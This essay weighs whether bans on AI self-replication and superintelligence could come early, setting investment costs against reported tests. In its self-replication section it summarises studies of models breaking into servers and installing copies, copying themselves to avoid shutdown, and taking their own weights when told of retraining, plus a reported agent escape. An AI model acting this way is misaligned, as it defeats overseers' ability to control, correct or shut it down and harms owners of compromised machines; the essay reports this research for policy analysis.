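Alphabet's total comes from its quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The $4 trillion is a Bank of England figure for potential exposure, not losses, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The largest sum, from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), is still mostly a projection. It would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or the telecommunications boom took. The sums overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice.

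Purchase commitments reduce how much money a company would save if a ban stopped its project, even if it hasn't built anything yet. A company that has signed a long contract for chips may have to pay for them even if it no longer wants them. If it has $100 billion left to spend on a project and has already committed $80 billion of it, a ban saves it only $20 billion, unless the contracts release it when the law changes.

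### How far economies depend on the build-out

Until recently the companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the capital spending of the five largest will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

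This borrowing gives people outside the technology industry a financial stake in the industry. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Pension funds and insurers are typical buyers of such bonds, so a ban that made some data centres unprofitable could cost them money even if they had never bought shares in an AI company.

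The data centre boom has raised US GDP by less than the amount spent on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the US economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The investment had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect is about 0.6% when it includes the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend.

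Furman also modeled a reversal of the boom. If construction and share prices both fell back, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, but he expected "nothing resembling a recession". Governments have accepted considerably larger losses for other purposes. In this model, a ban would do roughly this much damage at most, because banning one capability would not undo the whole boom.

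Others have described a much greater dependence. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the United States would basically be in a recession without data centres. Furman himself calculated in 2025 that without data centres and information technology, growth in the first half of that year would have been 0.1% at an annual rate (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). That calculation subtracts the investment and holds everything else constant. The later simulation is a better guide to the effects of a ban because it accounts for imports and for lower interest rates, which would help house-building and other industries that the boom has squeezed.

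However, Furman presents it as only one model's result, and a model estimated from decades of ordinary data may miss the kind of chain of defaults that worries the Bank of England. In addition, about half of the effect comes from share prices, which would react on the day governments announced a ban, long before anyone stopped work on a data centre.

Investors and suppliers already rely heavily on AI, but most of its intended users are only beginning to. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It also finds only small effects on productivity so far.

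### What the companies say they are building

No company sells AI self-replication, and no investor is waiting for it. Banning its use would cost companies almost no revenue, though they would have to pay to comply.

Several companies have said they want to build superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October that the company had hit "major milestones this quarter toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone" (Meta, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

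These statements do not all describe the same thing. Zuckerberg's milestones included the launch of Muse, Meta's AI agent. Muse is nowhere near surpassing humans at everything, so a ban on superintelligence would leave it on the market, whatever Meta calls it. But Safe Superintelligence was founded to build what such a ban would forbid. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Alphabet, which have the largest budgets for 2026, presented their October results.

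Current revenue comes from ordinary products. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter, and its advertising revenue grew 26%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Muse is still expensive to run, and Meta expects it to turn a profit only after computing costs fall sharply. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong growth in their cloud businesses as demand for AI rose (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as customers run more of their existing software there alongside AI.

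Investors pay for future profits, though, so their expectations can't be inferred from today's revenue. Wachter and Wachter try to infer them from the spending itself. They assume that companies would not invest so much unless they expected at least to break even, and calculate that breaking even would require the AI sector to become about 2.7 times more productive. That increase alone would add about five percentage points to US growth between now and 2030. This is far more than most economists' task-by-task estimates imply, but it does not require machines that surpass people at everything.

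Wachter and Wachter also consider scenarios with further jumps, and call the largest a singularity. They infer from share prices a roughly 4% chance per year of another jump after 2030. If they are right, the spending planned through 2027 could pay off without superintelligence, although the companies' share prices partly reflect the possibility of much larger gains.

The calculation depends on companies investing sensibly. They may instead be spending defensively, because each fears that a rival will get ahead. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research in which a race for future profits produces exceptionally large investment. In that case, the companies expect to earn less than their spending suggests. They could also gain from a limit that bound all of them, as rival states can gain by agreeing not to arm.

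### What a ban would cost investors

How hard investors would fight a ban on superintelligence depends on how much of a company's value relies on AI surpassing human ability. If that share is s and the company's whole business is worth V, a ban would cost the people who financed the company s × V. This assumes that the ban is permanent, binds every competitor, is credible to investors and doesn't affect the company's other products. V is already net of future investment, so the investment a ban would save shouldn't be subtracted from the loss.

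Suppose V is $1 trillion. The table compares two values of s, for a company without debt and for one that owes $500 billion. All the figures are invented.

| | s = 5% | s = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $50 billion | $600 billion |
| No debt: shareholders lose | $50 billion (5% of their stake) | $600 billion (60%) |
| $500 billion of debt: shareholders lose | $50 billion (10%) | $500 billion (100%) |
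| $500 billion of debt: lenders lose | Nothing | $100 billion |

At 5%, shareholders lose no more than they might after disappointing results. At 60%, a company without debt survives as a much smaller business, but one with $500 billion of debt is bankrupt because what remains is worth only $400 billion. Its lenders lose money too. Borrowing therefore matters most when s is high. A ban could then hurt banks and pension funds as well as shareholders, and a finance minister might oppose it for that reason alone.

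Opposition to a ban can be strong even when s is low. A lobbying campaign that reduced the chance of a ban by one percentage point would be worth $6 billion to investors if s is 60%, and $500 million if s is 5%, which is still more than all but a few campaigners for a ban could spend.

No company publishes its s, and the evidence supports only a rough ranking. It is probably low for Amazon, which would still have its shops and cloud customers, and close to 100% for a start-up with superintelligence as its only product. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably fall in between, since they already sell useful models but many of their investors are betting on much better ones. For some companies s could be negative. A software firm that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first and take its customers would be worth more under a ban that stopped the rival.

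### Commercial and military investment compared

Many people would say that commercial investment makes dangerous AI capabilities harder to ban than military investment does. A drone has one main purpose and one main kind of customer, but data centres serve search engines, hospitals, banks and schools. Carollo and colleagues think AI looks like a general-purpose technology because it spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. A government that restricts it risks losing benefits nobody has thought of yet.

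Many people have also gained from the AI boom. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so almost anyone with a pension invested in shares has benefited. Chip makers, power companies and construction workers have gained too. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, which gives exporting countries a reason to oppose limits even if they have no leading AI company.

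But large numbers of people do not always make an effective lobby. A saver with a tenth of their pension in the affected companies would lose 0.5% of the pension under a ban if s is 5%, and 6% if s is 60%. Few people would campaign over the smaller loss, and many might accept it in exchange for less risk from AI. Collyns (2026) also notes in *Data Centers* that the build-out has provoked heated opposition in the United States even while boosting the economy. House-builders and their customers have reason to resent it too, because it has helped push up interest rates.

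The founders, staff and large shareholders of a few companies would fight a ban hardest. In this respect the industry resembles an arms programme, but it has much more money to spend on persuasion.

Companies are also less able than armed forces to resist a ban. A government that bans a weapon gives up something it uses itself, and the officers advising it want to keep that weapon. When it bans a commercial product, others bear most of the direct loss. In the condition for accepting a ban (G > U + C + R), investors' losses mainly raise C, the political cost of stopping. They raise U, the value of the capability to the state, only to the extent that the government expects growth, taxes or military strength from it. Governments have often banned profitable products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, after industries had sold them for decades.

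A ban on superintelligence may face both kinds of obstacle. A government that regards superintelligence as decisive in war would have a high U even if no company expected to profit from it. Commercial investment would then make a ban harder still by supplying both the technology and a lobby for it, but even without the lobby, the government would have its own reason to refuse a ban.

The Bank of England's report also shows why financial officials might favour some limits. Besides the danger from AI borrowing, it warns that more capable agents and freely downloadable models are making cyber attacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability, and it mentions recent incidents that showed how hard such agents are to control. A central bank worried about both dangers would want governments to introduce a ban gradually, but would not necessarily oppose one.

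### What a narrow ban would spare

The best reply to the argument from commercial investment is that a narrow ban leaves most of the investment unaffected. Data centres can keep using the same chips to run the models that companies already sell, and demand for those models is growing. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers similarly spared civilian lasers.

The equipment also wears out. About 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, while its data centres last between seven and forty years. If governments gave several years' notice of a ban, companies could use most of their current chips for permitted work until they wore out, and plan the next generation around the new limit. Companies would find it harder to get out of their long purchase commitments than to phase out the equipment.

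The reply is strong for self-replication, since almost nobody's revenue depends on unauthorised copying. For superintelligence, it works only if the ban can separate the forbidden system from the better models that investors are counting on. Suppose that 5% of a $1 trillion company's value depends on building AI that surpasses humans at everything, and another 35% on models that improve on today's but stay below that level. A ban that stops only superintelligence would cost investors $50 billion. If regulators can enforce it only by halting the training of all larger models, the cost rises to $400 billion.

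An imprecise ban would cost $350 billion more than a precise one, or eight times as much. AI companies would therefore have good reason to support research into better ways of measuring dangerous capabilities if they expected some kind of ban. Otherwise, they might prefer the measurements to stay poor, because a government is less likely to adopt the more expensive ban.

Investors' expectations can also change much faster than companies can build data centres. If a company demonstrated tomorrow that superintelligence was two years away, s could jump from 5% to 60% without any new spending, and opposition to a ban would grow with it. A fall in AI share prices could reduce s just as quickly, although the data centres and debts would remain.

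## Can self-replication still be banned early?

Autonomous self-replication already exists, at least in laboratories. In early 2025, researchers reported AI systems making working copies of themselves, and in May 2026 another team described a model that broke into three computers in turn and installed itself on each. People who think there is still time to ban dangerous AI capabilities often point out that many of them do not exist yet, but a ban on self-replication can no longer come before the capability. Whether it would still be early in other respects depends on what it forbids.

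### What each test measured

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the easiest version of the task. They used 32 systems, each made of a language model and software that let it run commands on a computer. They told each system to copy itself to a machine it could already reach, but didn't tell it how. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran independently and answered requests. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

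Only models with enough general ability, measured by their score on a broad benchmark, could copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The researchers mainly used models whose weights anyone can download. A copy of a system built on a closed model would stop working if the company running the model switched off its servers.

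To survive without human help, a model must do more than copy itself to an accessible machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the other parts separately in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), which gave five leading models 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. With ten tries, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models struggled most with passing identity checks and making installations last. The team concluded in 2025 that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

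According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI thought they were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

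In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the break-in and the copying together. They told models to break into a server the team had prepared and leave a working AI system there. The table gives results for the first server, with and without the runs in which a model refused.

| Model | Released | What it copied | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
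|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Another model | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Another model | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Another model | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Another model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Another model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen, a freely available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 81% therefore measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 could put someone else's model on a machine it had broken into. The highest rate for a model copying itself was 33%. The paper's summary compares the 81% with Opus 4's 6%, but the intermediate version had already reached 16%. The increase from 16% to 81% was still fivefold and took about three months.

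In the most striking run, the researchers gave a Qwen model in Canada a single instruction. It installed a copy of itself on a machine in the United States, which then installed a copy in Finland, which installed another in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The run showed that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. When they repeated the later steps many times with a different Qwen model, it succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again without refusals.

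### What the tests leave open

Each of Palisade's servers had one simple weakness and none of the defences of a well-run network, and the researchers told the model where to find its target. On the internet, it would have to find a machine that it could break into and that had the expensive processors needed to run a copy. Few servers have such processors, and Air and colleagues think the search would probably be the main obstacle. But they did not train any model for the task or tune their software to it, so a determined attacker might do better.

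The models in these tests were also following instructions. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Some experiments did produce such behaviour without a direct order. Pan and colleagues describe systems that copied themselves after learning, during an unrelated task, that someone intended to shut them down. Air and colleagues cite another experiment, in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% otherwise. The researchers designed these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

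A sceptic can also cite *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape human control. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", its lowest grade, because the two studies it had on replication conflicted. But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, before the Palisade test. The two studies also partly tested different abilities, and a model can be good at copying itself to an open machine but bad at paying for one.

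No study they reviewed gave strong evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory, and they write that responsible researchers may never be able to provide it for the most dangerous properties. Somebody would have to release an AI system on the open internet to find out for certain whether it could survive there. This is an extreme case of the problem Collingridge described, because governments that wait for conclusive evidence would probably get it only once the harm had occurred.

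### Where the capability stands

Self-replication has clearly crossed only the first of the four thresholds, existence, and only in an easy form. No test described here shows an AI system withstanding people's attempts to remove it. Existence is therefore more a matter of degree for self-replication than it was for the rifle laser, which either burned a retina or did not.

Dedicated investment is the hardest threshold to judge. The results above did not require any, because the success rate rose from 6% to 81% when a company released better general models. The company in the earlier example acquired the skill of unmasking letter-writers in much the same way. The military and commercial spending described so far has other stated purposes, but neither intelligence agencies nor criminals publish what they spend on cyber tools. Air and colleagues argue that criminals and state-aligned groups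 have reasons to want such systems, including spying, evading sanctions and keeping access to a network after its owners respond to a break-in. Malicious software that spreads by itself is already common, so an AI version could begin as an upgrade to an existing tool, with no visible new programme.

In December 2025, AISI reported limited evidence of models replicating outside controlled environments. OpenAI agents have since broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, according to Fortune (2026), but an agent can escape without copying itself.

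Reliance is the most distant threshold. A lawful business could hardly depend on software that spreads without permission, because its customers and insurers would object as soon as they found out. But businesses do depend heavily on software that copies itself with permission, and a careless definition could ban that too.

### Whose permission counts

The term "self-replication" can cover very different abilities. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades it on a scale from 0 to 5. At the bottom, a system copies its own files within its working folder, and near the top it spreads across a network. Eight models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts at tasks from the lower levels. A treaty that defined self-replication by the bottom of this scale would make it illegal for an AI system to back itself up.

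The Fudan definition avoids that by requiring a separate, running copy with the same functions. But it still includes a routine operation in cloud computing, in which software often starts more copies of an online service on other machines when demand rises and shuts them down when demand falls. If the service is an AI model and an AI agent manages it, the agent may be copying itself many times a day. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses this job to test for self-replication. One experiment adds an automatic process that keeps shutting copies down to free resources, to find out whether the agent will replicate to stay running. The harmless and worrying cases may involve the same technical steps, and the difference is whether the agent stays within the limits people set for it.

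"Without authorisation" is the natural way to express this, but two people may have to give permission: whoever operates the AI system and whoever owns the computer that receives the copy. If a criminal orders an agent to spread, a human has authorised the copying, and a rule that asked only for "human authorisation" would let it through. Requiring both permissions gives sensible answers in the main cases:

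| Case | Operator agrees? | Computer's owner agrees? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts more copies within its quota | Yes, in advance | Yes | No |
| Researchers test copying on their own machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent exceeds its quota to avoid a shutdown | No | Only up to the quota | Yes |
| A criminal sends an agent into other people's servers | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent escapes and spreads by itself | No | No | Yes |

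For cloud services, no person approves each copy, so the owner has to give permission in advance and set a maximum number of copies. This makes the rule easy to apply. If the owner allows fifty copies and the agent starts a fifty-first, it has broken the rule.

The word "itself" is also a problem. A ban on AI systems copying themselves would not have covered what Claude did in the Palisade test, since it installed Qwen. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine, so a rule about stealing or transferring weights could also miss the case. Each time, an AI system ended up running on a computer that another AI system had taken over. A better rule would forbid installing AI agents without both permissions, whichever model they run on and wherever the weights come from.

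### Banning the ability

A capability ban is too late for the simple form of self-replication. Every model that completed Palisade's test was publicly available. The Qwen models among them are on an unknown number of private computers, so governments could not recall them even if they banned new models with the ability.

Engineers also could not remove the ability to self-replicate without removing much of what makes a model useful. To copy itself, a model has to find its way around an unfamiliar computer, move large files, install software and fix whatever goes wrong. Companies pay for AI that can do these things. Breaking into computers is a more specialised skill, but the people who protect networks need it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Pan and colleagues' finding that replication appears above a certain level of general ability also suggests that the two are hard to separate.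 A ban would in effect limit general models, and all their investors would oppose it.

Governments could set the limit higher and ban only systems that can survive on the open internet while people try to remove them. That ban would probably still be early. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes a similar capability in its highest tier for loss of control, where a model can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". But regulators would have to decide when a model had reached that level, and the companies' experience with such limits is discouraging.

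In explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models came close to some of these levels, and the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its main example was biology, where models passed most of the quick tests but longer studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before those studies ended. A treaty limit on robust self-replication would face the same difficulty, and the dispute over the result would be between governments rather than colleagues.

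Both companies have given self-replication less weight in their own policies. OpenAI once treated it as a critical risk, according to Pan and colleagues. In April 2025 OpenAI listed it as a research category, meaning a possible source of severe harm that did not yet meet the criteria for formal tracking. Air and colleagues point out that self-replication therefore no longer holds up releases.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues write that the company removed it from the thresholds entirely in February 2026. But according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had already turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching it led to more testing and faster preparation but no longer triggered safeguards automatically. The July 2026 version has four thresholds: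 two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

The companies may have moved the limit because their models were approaching it. Anthropic says the abilities it first had in mind turned out not to need the stricter safeguards. The dates give this some support, since Anthropic made the change well before models scored highly on Palisade's test. If Anthropic is right, simple copying is less dangerous than people feared in 2023, and governments gain less from banning it. Either way, campaigners who want a lasting limit cannot rely on these policies.

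### Banning the building and release

A narrower ban would forbid building, releasing or running AI systems that install copies without both permissions. The ability itself would remain lawful, as the ability to blind did under the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The ban would cost investors little. It would come after the ability had appeared in tests, but before lawful businesses depended on unauthorised copying and possibly before anyone had used it on a large scale.

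A ban on building is simpler than a ban on release. It applies to someone who sets out to make a self-spreading system, and prosecutors could look for evidence of purpose in instructions, code and messages. A ban on release has to cover general models whose developers never intended them to spread. Its strictest version would require developers to guarantee that a model will never copy itself without permission, which no developer could honestly do today. In Palisade's test, GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused only four of 40 times. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time at the first server, never at the second and 78% at the third.

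These figures show that refusals depend heavily on circumstances. They do not show that the models would break the proposed rule, because the researchers owned the servers and had agreed to everything. A rule that required a strict guarantee of compliance would keep most capable models off the market, so it would be about as burdensome as a ban on the ability. A workable rule would instead require testing before release, secure storage of the weights, limits on what agents can access, and a way to stop them.

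A company that keeps a model's weights private can take all of these precautions. While it controls the servers, it can watch what its agents do and cut them off, and the model cannot copy itself elsewhere without stealing its weights.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are a harder case. A person who downloads a model and installs it on their own computer has not broken the rule, because a human did the copying and the computer's owner agreed. The developer does not break it just by publishing the weights, either. But after publication the developer can no longer monitor the model or switch it off, and anyone can undo its safety training by training it further. Few developers could publish a capable model if the law held them responsible for everything later users did, but freeing them from all such responsibility would limit the ban on release to closed models, which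 are easier to control.

Governments could allow a model to be published unless tests showed that it was good at spreading through defended networks. They have little time to set such a rule. AISI cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. On that schedule, an open model as generally capable as Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared between June and October 2026. The gap was smaller for one pair of models on Palisade's test, where the open Qwen3.6-27B already matched the closed GPT-5.4. Governments therefore have a few months after a new closed model appears before similar capabilities are available to everyone.

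The window for banning self-replication closes separately for each level of ability, when somebody publishes a model that has it. Unlike the window in the investment argument, it does not depend on money. A rule that came too late for the models of 2026 could still apply to those of 2028, and the later models matter more if the ability to survive against defenders has yet to appear.

### A criminal who ignores the rule

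Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries, and people still do it. One more offence would not deter a criminal willing to release a self-spreading AI system. The equipment is also cheap, since the smaller Qwen models run on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, according to Air and colleagues. A state's intelligence service might ignore a ban too, and cyber weapons are in the dead zone for arms control that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

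The objection is serious for a rule that works only if criminals obey it. But the harm from self-replication, unlike the harm from most weapons, depends on how fast copies spread compared with how fast defenders remove them. Suppose each copy tries once an hour to install another. If a third of the attempts succeed, one copy becomes about a thousand within a day. If 6% succeed, it becomes about four. If defenders also remove 6% of all copies every hour, the slower system dies out, but they would have to remove more than 25% an hour to stop the faster one.

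These rates are similar to those in Palisade's tests, but the calculation assumes an endless supply of equally vulnerable machines, which the real internet does not have. Even so, defenders today would be far too slow. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If half of all copies survived for ten days, defenders would remove only about 0.3% of them an hour.

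The most useful part of a ban may therefore be the duties it places on people who obey the law. Cloud providers and owners of large servers could be required to check which AI models are running on their machines, report any that nobody authorised and shut them down quickly. Such checks are possible because a copy moves a lot of data and puts an unusual load on the processors, although ordinary AI work can look much the same. Better security would lower the share of attempts that succeed, and faster reporting would raise the share of copies removed, whether or not criminals know about the ban. These duties have to be in place beforehand, because a fast-spreading system would leave only a few hours to respond, too little time for a cloud provider to build a monitoring system.

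## Can superintelligence still be banned early?

AI systems have already copied themselves in laboratories, but nobody has built superintelligence in the strict sense used so far, so no army or business relies on it. Governments could therefore ban it at an earlier stage than blinding lasers, which already existed when they were banned. But the main proposals for stopping superintelligence would limit the training of general AI models, in which companies have invested heavily.

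### How close AI has come

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, as described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation. In November the company released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. Yet when the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met its standard for staff on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

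Whether this mixed record amounts to superintelligence depends on the definition. Two of the definitions below come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another comes from *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay in the online magazine Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI.

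| Superintelligence is AI that... | Source | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| beats the best humans at some hard intellectual task | Loose everyday use | Yes |
| is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | MIRI, introduction | No |
| could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | MIRI, treaty text | No sign of it, but nobody can test it directly |
| is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions | Miotti | No |

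The loose definition would make any ban late, while the one that requires superiority at everything would keep a dangerous system legal if it had a single weakness. A ban on AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks would not apply to a system that could design a pandemic and shut down any power grid but wrote poor research reports. Real models may already be this uneven. Miotti cites the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

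MIRI's draft treaty names the ability to destroy humanity as the danger, but no inspector could safely check whether a system has it. Governments would therefore presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission. They would not need to prove what the finished system could do or what the developer wanted.

### From a statement to a treaty

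In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. The tens of thousands of people who signed include Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Miotti says that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits, up to a ban.

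The statement contains no technical limit, which helps to explain how people who agree on little else could sign it. MIRI's draft describes what such a prohibition might involve:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations (FLOP) | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
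| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping computing power worth more than 16 H100 chips in one place or network | Only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification | Banned |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger group of chips and move it to a declared site. Owners could keep their chips, and existing large data centres could stay where they are, under inspection. A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

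The United States and China would manage the system together, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Before anyone started a run in the monitored range, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The developer would have to let officials review all of its training code and data, though inspectors could not take any data away.

This is a severe form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. American companies would be showing their methods to Chinese inspectors, and Chinese companies theirs to American inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, they would do this only for runs below 10^24 operations, which would no longer be the most advanced work. But the methods would still be valuable, and either government might worry about what the other could do with them if the treaty collapsed.

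### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of sixteen chips is meant to leave small users alone without letting them reach the banned level in secret. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen of them do

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

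To reach 10^24 operations, they would need

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues make a more pessimistic assumption, that the chips use a less precise number format. The chips could then work more than twice as fast, crossing the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week and reaching the banned level in two years. Somebody with sixteen unmonitored chips could therefore fairly easily do a medium-sized training run without approval, but a banned one would take a long time.

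That protection weakens as researchers find better methods. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today and assumes the slower chip speed.

| Years of further research | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|
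| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |

After four years of ordinary research progress, a small group could do in three weeks what now takes it five years. This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing, though Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

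Enforcing a ban on research would mean monitoring people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose interviews, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. They would also keep a list of approved techniques, so that an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would suggest forbidden research somewhere else. But a new algorithm can fit in a short document, and satellites can't detect someone writing one. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, and the limits on computing depend on it.

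### A narrow aim with broad effects

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Nobody thinks DeepSeek-R1 is superintelligent, but under the treaty no company could train another model on that scale. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1 itself.

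Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but these are too hard to predict before training. They instead set a low limit on computing to leave a margin for better algorithms, and much of that margin is gone. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit of 10^24 operations in December 2026 achieves about as much as 4.3 × 10^24 did in August 2025, when the limit was just below the leading models. A developer that stayed within the limit could now roughly match DeepSeek-R1.

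A ban on a system that does not exist would thus stop companies from training models as large as those they already sell. In the earlier example of a company worth $1 trillion, MIRI's limit would cost investors at least as much as the imprecise ban, $400 billion, because it would also prevent companies from replacing many of their current models with new ones of the same size. Companies are not spending around $800 billion a year to sell the same models for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would mean giving up the American lead.

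The distinction between dedicated and general investment protected civilian lasers in 1995, but it does little to protect general models under the draft. Much less money is spent specifically on superintelligence than on large models, but the draft would restrict both. Governments could raise the threshold to spare more of the industry, but they would then have less margin if a dangerous ability appeared sooner than expected.

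### Whether a government would want it

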